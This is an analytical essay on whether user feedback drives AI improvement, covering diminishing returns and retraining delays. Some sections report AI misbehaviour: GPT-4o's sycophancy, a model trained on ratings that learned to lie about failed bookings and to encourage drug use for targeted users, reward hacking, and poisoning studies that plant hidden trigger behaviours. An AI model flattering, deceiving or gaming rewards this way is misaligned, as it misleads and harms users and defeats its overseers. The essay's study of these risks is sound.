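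On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday and by Sunday had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

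OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the new reward and other changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

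The checks before release failed partly because they also relied on users' approval. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

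### Manipulation learned from ratings

Months before the GPT-4o incident, Williams and colleagues studied the effects of optimising a model directly for users' ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get bad ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should go at all. In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist about temptations such as drug use. The model learned to encourage users to give in when doing so got a good rating.

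Even when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave it only to them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell little even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model replaced its lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

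All the users were simulated, so the experiment couldn't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, published at about the same time, in which Wen and others found that training on human ratings can lead a model to mislead the raters about factual and coding answers.

Real users' ratings have since added support. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They flagged those in which the AI might leave users with false beliefs, or take over their moral judgments or personal decisions. The flagged interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Interactions in which users had acted on the AI's judgments or words, often with signs of regret,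 were rated well below average.

These results show that the ratings are biased, but they don't show that training on them made Claude manipulative. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the problem didn't get much better or worse. A developer that combines users' ratings with other evidence may therefore avoid the worst effects that Williams and colleagues found.

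### When real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulated environment, a cheating model just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish, so Cursor can treat each attempted hack as a bug report.

This is a good argument when the user suffers from the failure, notices it in time and reacts in a way the developer records. A programmer whose code won't run usually meets all three conditions. The Claude ratings are also consistent with the argument's limits, since people who regretted what they had done gave low ratings, while people who had come to believe something false had no reason to complain.

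User feedback fails to discourage cheating when the cheating pleases the user, as it did at Meta and in OpenAI's A/B test. It can also fail when users are annoyed but the developer discards the evidence, as Cursor did with broken tool calls. Jackson and colleagues say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is true by definition, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt.

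The GPT-4o incident gives Cursor some support, because within days, wide release exposed a fault that smaller tests had missed. But people at OpenAI had to notice the fault and reverse the update. Continuing to train on the same ratings might have made it worse.

### Deliberate poisoning

Some users may give bad feedback on purpose. In the 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks how a developer that pools lessons could stop users from planting hidden behaviours in the shared model. Experiments on targeted attacks suggest that millions of honest users would not outweigh a few attackers.

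In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 malicious documents could make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. When they fine-tuned finished models, the number of bad examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of these hidden behaviours.

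Users who can only rate answers have less power over a model than someone who writes its training documents. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated one malicious user among many honest ones and found that a few hundred interactions could shift a small open model's answers for everyone. In multiple-choice tests, the effect persisted even when ordinary examples outnumbered malicious ones 100 to 1. False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. They appeared in only 16% of those answers when half of 10,000 examples were malicious. Commercial developers may also have filters that the team couldn't test.

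More clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where bad examples had little effect alone but created a hidden behaviour once the team added similar clean ones, probably because the contrast taught the model what the trigger was. The attack still needed a minimum number of bad examples.

Careless errors behave differently from targeted attacks. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted random parts of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage $\Delta$ was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. If ratings work similarly, a growing user base would dilute careless ratings but offer little protection against a targeted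 attack, and it would probably contain more attackers.

### What a forecast should count

A forecast that ties capability to the number of users has to allow for bias that users share. Suppose $n$ users rate an answer, and each rating equals the answer's true quality plus a shared bias $b$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average rating then has a mean squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

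With $b = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 5$, going from 100 users to 10,000 cuts the error from 0.50 to about 0.25. Nearly all the remaining error is bias, so going from 10,000 to a million removes only another 0.0025, and the developer learns almost nothing more about quality.

Training harder on the biased score can make a model perform worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing on a preference reward model. The reward kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell, so a forecaster who saw only the reward would have recorded steady progress. Performance improved when a language model periodically read the answers and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model favoured.

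How much weight a forecast of AI capabilities should give to growth in use depends on what the new users do with the model. If they use it for code that has to run, their reactions can correct the model, provided the developer records the failures properly. If they mostly want company, the developer may get many more heart reactions and a model that is better at getting them but no more capable.

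## How much one more user adds

The data flywheel's second premise is that data from an additional user still improves the model. Evidence from coding, web search and retail forecasting suggests that this is true for rare tasks, but that developers soon have all the data they can use for common ones. A forecast needs the marginal value of use, meaning the improvement from one more user given how many the developer already has. If a product already has a hundred million users, the next million could add almost nothing.

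### Two laws of diminishing returns

A model's error often falls as a power of the amount of training data:

$$E(n) = E_\infty + A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $n$ is the number of useful interactions and $E_\infty$ is the error that no amount of this data would remove. The rest, $A\,n^{-\alpha}$, is the reducible error, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly it falls. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, ten times the data cuts the reducible error by about 21%, since $10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$. Halving it takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the data. One more interaction reduces the error by about $\alpha A\,n^{-\alpha-1}$, so with the same $\alpha$, each new interaction after a tenfold increase in data reduces the error by only about 8% as much as before.

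The second law counts the distinct kinds of situation that users have brought to the model:

$$K(n) = c\,n^{\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, ten times as many users, each as active as before, encounter about 3.2 times as many kinds of situation. Both exponents are illustrative and were not measured on a deployed model.

The two laws are connected. The slope of the second, $\beta c\,n^{\beta-1}$, is the chance that the next interaction will be of a kind nobody has brought before. If a model fails in every kind of interaction it hasn't encountered and succeeds in all the others, its error rate equals that chance, so $\alpha = 1-\beta$.

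| Error exponent $\alpha$ | Reducible error removed by ten times the data | Data needed to halve it | Matching novelty exponent $\beta$ | Kinds of situation met by ten times the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 1,024 times as much | 0.9 | 7.9 times as many |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times as much | 0.7 | 5.0 times as many |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 times as much | 0.5 | 3.2 times as many |

Improvement can therefore be slow even when users still have things to teach. In the top row, new users keep bringing unfamiliar situations, but the work is so varied that each lesson applies to very little of it.

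Stone (2025), in *Why bigger training sets must yield diminishing returns*, argues that diminishing returns are inevitable for any AI system. According to Stone's proof, adding one item to a training set of $n$ items cannot provide more than

$$\Delta H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{n+1}{n}$$

bits of information. These limits add up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$, so all the items from the second to the millionth would together supply at most ten bits. That is plausible for a million measurements of one quantity, where each new measurement mostly confirms the earlier ones. Taken literally, it can't be right for a million unrelated facts, since a single random seven-digit phone number contains about 23 bits. How quickly returns diminish depends on whether new users repeat what earlier ones did.

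It is also hard to predict the rest of a curve from its early part. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) estimates how much data a model will need by fitting four kinds of curve to its performance. All four flatten, but the arctangent approaches a ceiling while the logarithm rises without limit. A developer could fit both to the same early results and reach very different conclusions about the value of its next ten million users.

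### The thousandth consultant and the millionth

In the 2026 essay, Patel expects accelerating returns to being ahead, but in December 2025 Patel expected diminishing returns from deployment. Patel imagined a developer sending out AI consultants. Each of the first thousand would learn a lot on the job, and each of the next thousand would learn less. Patel doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and suggested that improvement might follow a power law in the number of deployed copies.

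With an exponent of 0.1, going from one consultant to a thousand would remove half the reducible error, and the next 999,000 would remove half of what was left. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first thousand would greatly overestimate the later gains.

Patel's argument is an intuition about consulting, and a good reply is that some situations are rare but important. If a situation comes up in one task in a million, a developer with 1,000 agents, each doing ten tasks a day, would wait 100 days on average to see it, while a developer with a million such agents would see it about ten times a day. If mishandling it does enough damage, an employer can't take the human out of the job until the model gets it right. The last few lessons could then matter more to customers than the first few thousand, even if they barely change the average error.

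Dong and colleagues, who built the Echo system at Tencent, make a commercial version of this argument. They say that professional use exposes a model to rare requirements and private business logic that don't appear on the internet, and that a developer can turn this exposure into a lasting advantage. But they measured how often programmers accepted suggestions overall, so their results don't show how much the model improved on rare cases.

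The reply is right that reliability is valuable, but more use may be a very inefficient way to get it. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. If all the error is reducible, cutting it to a tenth in this way takes 100 times as much data when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and ten billion times as much when $\alpha$ is 0.1. A developer would do better to identify the rare cases and build practice environments for them or pay experts to demonstrate the answers. For this purpose, a large user base helps mainly by revealing that a problem exists, and one or two sightings might be enough.

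A rare lesson also has to be useful to somebody else. In the same 2025 essay, Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel answered that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A model deployed in a thousand laboratories might learn something new in each and still be no better prepared for the next laboratory.

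This makes Patel's argument more consistent than it first appears. Patel thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on company-specific skills, which suggests that a millionth consultant would still have plenty to learn. But if most of what the consultant learns is useful only to one client, it would improve that client's version of the model and do little for the shared one. A forecast of pooled learning should count only the new kinds of situations that other users will also meet, whereas the novelty law counts them all.

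### Echo's scaling curve

Dong and colleagues directly tested the effect of more usage data with Echo, which trains Tencent's autocomplete model on the code programmers leave in place. They trained the model on between 30,000 and 200,000 samples. Apart from some outliers, which the team attributes to unstable training, its scores rose with the amount of data and did not plateau.

This is weak evidence about how a larger user base would affect a general-purpose model. The team ran the test only on Python code because they were short of computing power. They also scored the model offline with BLEU, which measures how closely the model's output overlaps with a reference answer. A higher BLEU score doesn't show that the code works or that a programmer would accept it.

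The lack of a plateau is also compatible with steeply diminishing returns. With an error exponent of 0.1, going from 30,000 to 200,000 samples, a less than sevenfold increase, would remove about 17% of the reducible error, and the curve would still be rising at the end. Dong and colleagues conclude that they can keep improving the model just by accumulating more interactions. They may be right, but each further improvement of the same size could require several times as much data as the last.

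More users would probably not have helped Tencent much at this scale. Its main training set of 50,000 samples equaled less than 2% of one day's requests. This comparison exaggerates the surplus somewhat, because the editor keeps sending requests as a programmer types, and many concern the same code. But even if only one request in fifty produced a usable sample, one day's traffic would fill the main training set and four days' would fill the largest set in the scaling test. A competitor with a tenth of the users could collect the same amounts in about ten and forty days.

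So the limits were selecting good samples and having the computing power to train on them. The team's work on the data mixture supports this. As the dataset grew, the best proportion of training examples in which the model should suggest nothing fell, because the model learned that simple pattern early. Ten times as much traffic with the usual mix would also contain ten times as many examples of patterns the model had already learned.

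### What search engines gain from more searches

Search engines have a longer record of learning from users, whose clicks on results are evidence of what they wanted. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) report the cleanest experiment in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, which they ran with Cliqz, a small Munich search engine that has since closed. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of click data the algorithm could use.

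In April 2020, Cliqz produced results for 5,000 German users' queries using 12 different amounts of data, from 0.1% of what it had to all of it. The researchers drew equal numbers of queries from five groups, ranging from the most popular to the rarest. Two research assistants and several hundred people recruited online then rated results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

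For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, at which point it was about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. People entered each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74% of searches.

The experiment may exaggerate the value of data for rare queries because of how Cliqz imitated a smaller data set. It multiplied each click count by the chosen fraction and rounded down, so a link with a single recorded click disappeared at every level below 100%. A search engine with half as many users would still have had an even chance of recording that click. Klein and colleagues point to two simplifications that have the opposite effect. A smaller search engine would have noisier counts and less data for tuning its algorithm.

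The experiment doesn't show whether enough data would have made Cliqz as good as Google on rare queries. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) concludes from Microsoft's search logs that giving Microsoft Google's click and query data might change market shares only a little. The two findings are compatible. Bing already had far more data than Cliqz, so it was probably further along the same curve of diminishing returns, and people may not switch search engines when results improve slightly.

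Language models may also need fewer repetitions of a rare request than a search engine does. The search engine Cliqz could use clicks from similar queries, but it still had to learn which web page people wanted. A language model can often work out an unfamiliar request from general knowledge. The findings from search engines are better evidence about tasks where the answer depends on local or recent information that the model could learn only from use.

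### More users or more from each user

A developer can get more data by attracting new users or by learning more about the ones it has. Schaefer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that the two reinforce each other at Yahoo, whose search engine learned more efficiently from additional users when it had more data on each one.

In a 2019 draft of the study, Schaefer and Sapi analysed about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in 2010. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. More searches for a keyword improved its success rate, with diminishing returns. But among keywords that started with a 25% success rate and received 10,000 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points when the users had long histories on Yahoo and by 4.8 points when they had short ones.

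Schaefer and Sapi argue that a click is more informative when the search engine has data on the person who made it, because the engine can then use the click to improve results for similar people. But they didn't assign users to keywords at random, so frequent users may have searched for things whose results were easier to improve. If their explanation is right, doubling a product's users could less than double what its developer learns from them, because new users have short histories.

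Amazon's demand forecasts are a case where breadth was of almost no help. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, compared the effects of forecasting more products, $N$, with those of having a longer sales record for each product, $T$. In theory, forecast errors should shrink in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}},$$

so that four times as many products would halve the first part of the error and a record four times as long would halve the second. In practice, longer records improved the forecasts and additional products made essentially no difference.

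Amazon gained little from data on more products because one product's sales apparently didn't help much in predicting another's. Echo's lessons did carry over to programmers outside Tencent, probably because programmers everywhere use the same languages and libraries. We don't know whether a hospital's use of a model would help an accountant, and we can't find out from a total count of users.

Learning more about each user can even bring increasing returns. Schaefer (2025), in *When should we expect non-decreasing returns from data in prediction tasks?*, considers a company that knows $k$ facts about a customer and wants to predict another, such as whether the customer will like a film. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two such facts, and suppose the correlations average zero. The expected share of the variation that the $k$ facts explain is then

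$$E[R_k^2] = k\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\;E\!\left[\frac{1}{1-R_{k-1}^2}\right].$$

$\mathrm{Var}(\rho)$ is the share that one fact explains alone. If returns were constant, $k$ facts would explain $k$ times as much. The last factor is greater than one and grows as facts accumulate, so later facts add more than earlier ones. If one fact explains 1% on average, and we treat the averages as exact, ten facts explain about 11% and twenty about 27%. A new fact also helps the company interpret the facts it already had.

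Schaefer finds that if the correlations don't average zero, returns usually fall at first, because new facts overlap with old ones, and then rise. In a test on film ratings from the MovieLens website, returns increased across 2,000 variables. But the theory assumes that the company already knows exactly how the facts are related, which it could learn only from an enormous number of users. The theory therefore describes an established service getting to know one customer better. For AI, that supports long memories and per-customer learning more than a race for new users.

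### Why returns differ by task, user and model

A model can learn nearly everything about some narrow tasks from a few thousand users, but other tasks keep changing, so even existing users continue to provide new information. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) estimates that text loses half its value for training a model to predict the next word in about seven to eight years. If usage data aged steadily at that rate, a product with a constant number of users would never accumulate the equivalent of more than about eleven years of fresh data, because new data would eventually only replace the value that older data had lost. Data about tax rules or software libraries probably ages much faster, so a developer would need a steady flow of users in those fields to keep its model from getting worse.

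Users also differ in what they can teach. A correction improves a model's knowledge only if the person making it knows something the model doesn't. Patel notes that a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work comes from the very best people. When a model is already better than most of its users at a task, ten thousand specialists may teach it more than ten million casual users. People without expertise can still report what happened, such as a program crashing or a customer refusing to pay, and those reports remain useful however good the model is. But the model usually learns from them only that something went wrong, not how to do the task better.

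A better model makes fewer mistakes, which gives it fewer mistakes to learn from. Suppose it learns only from failures. Let $L$ be the number it has learned from, $U$ the number of users and $t$ the time since release, and suppose all its error is reducible. Its error is $E = A\,L^{-\alpha}$, and failures accumulate at a rate proportional to $U E$. Solving these together gives, once many failures have accumulated,

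$$E \propto (U t)^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten times the users would cut the error by 54%, compared with 68% if every interaction were equally informative. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cut would be 19% instead of 21%. The correction is small when learning is slow, but it means that a good model learns less from each user task than a bad one does.

People also give better models harder work, which can produce new failures to train on. A curve measured on a fixed set of tasks would miss this. When Cursor extended live training from autocomplete to an agent that edits whole codebases, the agent could make mistakes that no amount of autocomplete data would have revealed. Data from the agent's users was therefore useful even if more autocomplete data would have added little.

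## How long it takes for experience to reach the model

The data flywheel's third premise is that lessons from use reach the model in time to matter. Coding assistants easily meet this condition because a programmer judges the work within an hour and the developer can update the model the same day. The premise is much weaker for work whose results take months to appear, and for the most capable models, which developers may hold back for months after training.

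### Where the time goes

A lesson reaches a model in five stages. The first is the wait for a usable signal, called the feedback latency. The developer then collects enough signals to train on, trains the model, tests it and releases it. These four stages make up the cycle time.

Programmers accept or ignore suggestions from Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, almost at once. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the company then needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The same cycle takes about five hours for Composer, which edits whole codebases. xAI's Grok 4.20 reportedly had a weekly cycle. Aigazine described it in February 2026 as deploying the model, collecting feedback, learning from it and validating the result with A/B tests.

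Having more users shortens the time it takes to collect signals, but not the time it takes to train or test a model, or for a developer to learn how one piece of work turned out. If a training step needs $B$ signals and each of $U$ users supplies $v$ of them an hour, collecting takes $B/(Uv)$ hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. A rival with a hundredth of the users would need about eight days to handle as many.

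Lessons also don't take effect until the next release. Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days and stops collecting data 30 days before each release to train and test the model. On release day, the new lessons are 30 to 90 days old, and 60 on average. If training and testing took 90 days and work on successive models overlapped, the developer could still release every 60 days, but the new lessons would be 120 days old on average.

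### Waiting for the outcome

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Composer received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most interactions were still short. They expected agents to take on longer jobs in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because users would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

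Whether Cursor gains or loses from this depends on how much clearer the feedback gets. Suppose a user who judged an edit every ten minutes now judges one finished job every four hours, so one judgment replaces 24. If both kinds of judgment measure the same thing with independent random errors, the typical error has to shrink to about a fifth of its previous size ($1/\sqrt{24}$) for the developer to learn as much. The developer also has to work out which of the agent's many actions caused the result. But a finished job shows whether the edits work together, which 24 separate judgments might never reveal.

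Outside programming, the wait can be far longer. Patel's test case for AI was a small business's taxes. The owner may approve the return the same afternoon, but the tax authority might not dispute a deduction for a year or more. A lender may need years to find out whether a borrower repays. Even code that works for its first hour can fail months later under heavier traffic. A developer can train on the quick reaction instead, but then it has the problem OpenAI had with thumbs-up ratings, where the fast signal diverged from the real outcome.

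A long wait delays lessons but doesn't stop them from arriving. A lender that uses a model for a thousand loans a day will eventually get about a thousand results a day, each about a decision made long before. By then, hardly anyone may be using the model that made those decisions. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, reports data from Vercel, a hosting company for web developers, that give AI models a half-life of six weeks. If a model's traffic kept halving at that rate, about a quarter of one percent would be left after a year. Vercel's customers probably switch models more readily than a bank would. The old results would still be useful for learning about borrowers, but what they show about the old model's tendencies might not apply to its successor.

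### Why a faster cycle doesn't create more data

If users supply a million useful signals a month, the developer ends the month with a million signals whether it trains once or 144 times. With a fixed flow of use, training more often can help in only two ways. It keeps the data on-policy, and it lets the developer deploy each improved model sooner, so more of the month's data comes from a better model.

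Tab shows why on-policy data matters. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Training changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward $J$:

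$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does, $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities. The average has to be over actions by the current model. After an update, the logged actions come from the previous version, so the formula no longer gives the right direction. A developer can correct for this by reweighting each old action by how likely the new model would be to take it, but the estimate gets noisier as the two versions become less similar.

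The Tab model that Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the amount of use stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Two-hour cycles helped Cursor remove suggestions that people didn't want, which improved the product, but the figures don't show that the new model can write code the previous one couldn't.

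The best evidence for the other benefit comes from the Microsoft Research study of small models playing text games. Dong and colleagues found that success rose as a model collected lessons from its attempts, then levelled off because the growing list filled its context window. After they trained the lessons into the weights, the model started from a higher level when it played again and found new lessons. So a developer gains from releasing an update quickly when the current version has little left to learn from its own attempts. A model could reach that point within 50 attempts at Frozen Lake or Sokoban. A product with millions of users doing varied work would probably take much longer, so its developer would lose less by waiting.

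Faster cycles also have drawbacks. If usage stays constant, halving the cycle length halves the data in each update, which is a problem when rewards are as noisy as Cursor's. Shorter cycles leave less time to test each version, too.

### What a delay does to growth

The effect of a delay depends on whether better models speed up learning. If use grows for unrelated reasons, such as a marketing campaign, a three-month delay makes every improvement arrive three months later. If better models speed up learning, by attracting more work or collecting better data, the delay lowers the growth rate.

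A simple model shows by how much. Let $C(t)$ be capability at time $t$, measured in years, and suppose that today's improvement depends on the model that was in use $\tau$ years ago:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k\,C(t-\tau)$$

The constant $k$ is the growth rate there would be without any delay. If capability grows exponentially, $C(t) = e^{rt}$, and substituting this gives

$$r = k\,e^{-r\tau}.$$

The growth rate $r$ appears on both sides of the equation because a faster-growing model improves more during the delay, so it learns from the experience of a version further behind the current one. The table gives $r$ for several delays.

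| Delay from action to improved model | Growth rate if $k = 1$ | Growth rate if $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.00 | 9.9 |
| 1 week | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| 1 month | 0.93 | 6.0 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.7 |

With $k = 1$, a three-month delay lengthens the time capability takes to double from about eight months to ten. With $k = 10$, the same delay lengthens it from 25 days to 66. Delay therefore slows growth proportionally more when growth would otherwise be fast. Better learning methods can't easily make up for this. With a three-month delay, a developer would need a $k$ of about 122 to grow as fast as it would with $k = 10$ and no delay.

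The equation leaves out diminishing returns because $k$ stays the same however much the model has learned. It also treats capability as one quantity with one delay, although a model may learn about code within hours and about lending over years. Nobody has published a measurement of $k$ for a general-purpose model that learns from its users. The gains reported so far look more like slow growth than fast. If growth is slow, cutting the delay from three months to five hours would raise the growth rate by less than a quarter.

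### Retraining when AI does the research

Researchers have studied training delays more closely in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers AI systems that have taken over AI research but must train each new generation from scratch. Davidson concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

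The argument starts from a rough estimate that, without retraining, software has to double in efficiency five times before the pace of progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Retraining adds a second step to each round of improvement, and the overall pace doubles only if both steps take half as long. A developer can halve the training time by using one doubling in efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation. So the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five, with five speeding up research and one shortening the training run. Going from five to six is a small increase, but if one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

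Forethought also gives results from a simple spreadsheet model, in which retraining causes a much longer delay. The model starts when AI has just automated AI research and algorithms are doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. It measures the time until capability becomes infinite, although real progress would hit a limit first.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months if the first run takes 30 days | Months if the first run takes 100 days |
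|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take roughly three times as long with 100-day runs and twice as long with 30-day runs. The two analyses differ because developers in the six-doublings argument shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, while in the spreadsheet research suddenly becomes ten times faster and training takes as long as before. If AI automates research gradually, the delay should therefore be smaller than the table shows.

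Even in the spreadsheet, developers don't start over each time they retrain. New training adds to what the model already has, and becomes more effective as algorithms improve. Effective training compute (the computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows from $1 \times 10^{29}$ operations to $2.5 \times 10^{29}$ after 100 days and $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ after 200. The version with retraining also uses half its computation for training, while the other version uses all of it for research, so some of the slowdown may come from doing less research rather than from waiting.

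Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain how training runs could stop being a limit. If the first run takes $T$ months and each later one takes a fraction $q$ of the time of the one before, then even an endless series of runs takes only

$$T + qT + q^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-q}$$

months. With a first run of two months, the total is 20 months if $q = 0.9$ and eight if $q = 0.75$. The developer has to spend some of its efficiency gains on shorter runs, so models improve less from one run to the next.

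Both works are about AI-led research, and neither includes users or the data they produce. The estimate of five doublings comes from the history of software research, so it can't be used to estimate what a better model would learn from its customers. Two points also apply to learning from deployment. A delay holds back progress most when progress would otherwise be fast, and developers can shorten training by giving up some capability.

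They can't shorten the wait for an outcome in the same way. If every round also needs $w$ months for results to come in, $n$ rounds take

$$nw + T\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

months. With $T = 2$ and $q = 0.75$, ten rounds take about seven and a half months when $w = 0$. When $w = 6$, they take more than five and a half years, and the total keeps growing with every further round. This applies only when each round depends on how the previous model's work turned out. A model can study a thousand past loans at once, but if it tries a new way of lending, it has to wait to see who repays.

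### Small updates and new base models

Deployment learning doesn't usually require retraining from scratch. Cursor adjusts existing weights, and Eth and Davidson list shorter fine-tuning, better prompts and better software around the model as ways AI research can also avoid long training runs. The question is how long a developer can keep adjusting the same model before needing a new one.

One limit is that a model can forget old skills as it learns new ones. On the game Frozen Lake, Dong and colleagues compared their on-policy method, which trains a model on its own responses, with an off-policy version that trains it to copy a teacher's responses. The off-policy version taught the game less well and clearly lowered the model's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, while the on-policy method barely changed that score.

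This result is only indirect evidence for short cycles, which keep data on-policy. The off-policy responses came from a teacher with extra information, whereas a developer with a slow cycle would use responses from an older version of its own model. The comparison also covered just 40 training steps. Losses too small to notice over 40 steps could add up over the roughly 1,750 updates a year that Cursor's five-hour cycle allows.

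Full retraining avoids most of this problem because the developer can mix old and new data from the start. The developer can also make the model larger or change its design. But the new model doesn't inherit the adjustments in the old weights, so the developer has to train it on the same things again, using logs that another model produced or collecting new logs.

OpenAI has combined the two approaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* lists GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 as releases within a single year. But GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first model with a completely retrained base since GPT-4.5, about 14 months earlier. A lesson that OpenAI could add in post-training may have reached users in the next release, a month or two later, while anything that needed a new base model could have waited over a year.

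Google updates its small models much faster than its large ones. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash arrived in September, three weeks after its predecessor, while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised for June, still hadn't appeared. Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can test different changes at once. Google also discarded some candidates for the Pro model because they didn't improve enough on Flash. If the pattern holds elsewhere, lessons from use will reach small models first and the most capable models later. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* describes a broader plan to speed up releases, with new models and updates almost every month, which Google announced while Gemini 4 was still in pretraining.

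Releases have become more frequent across the industry. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of 2026 and September 22, or one every 19 days. Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. But these counts combine different product lines. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, so someone who always used the latest Opus model waited about two months for each new one.

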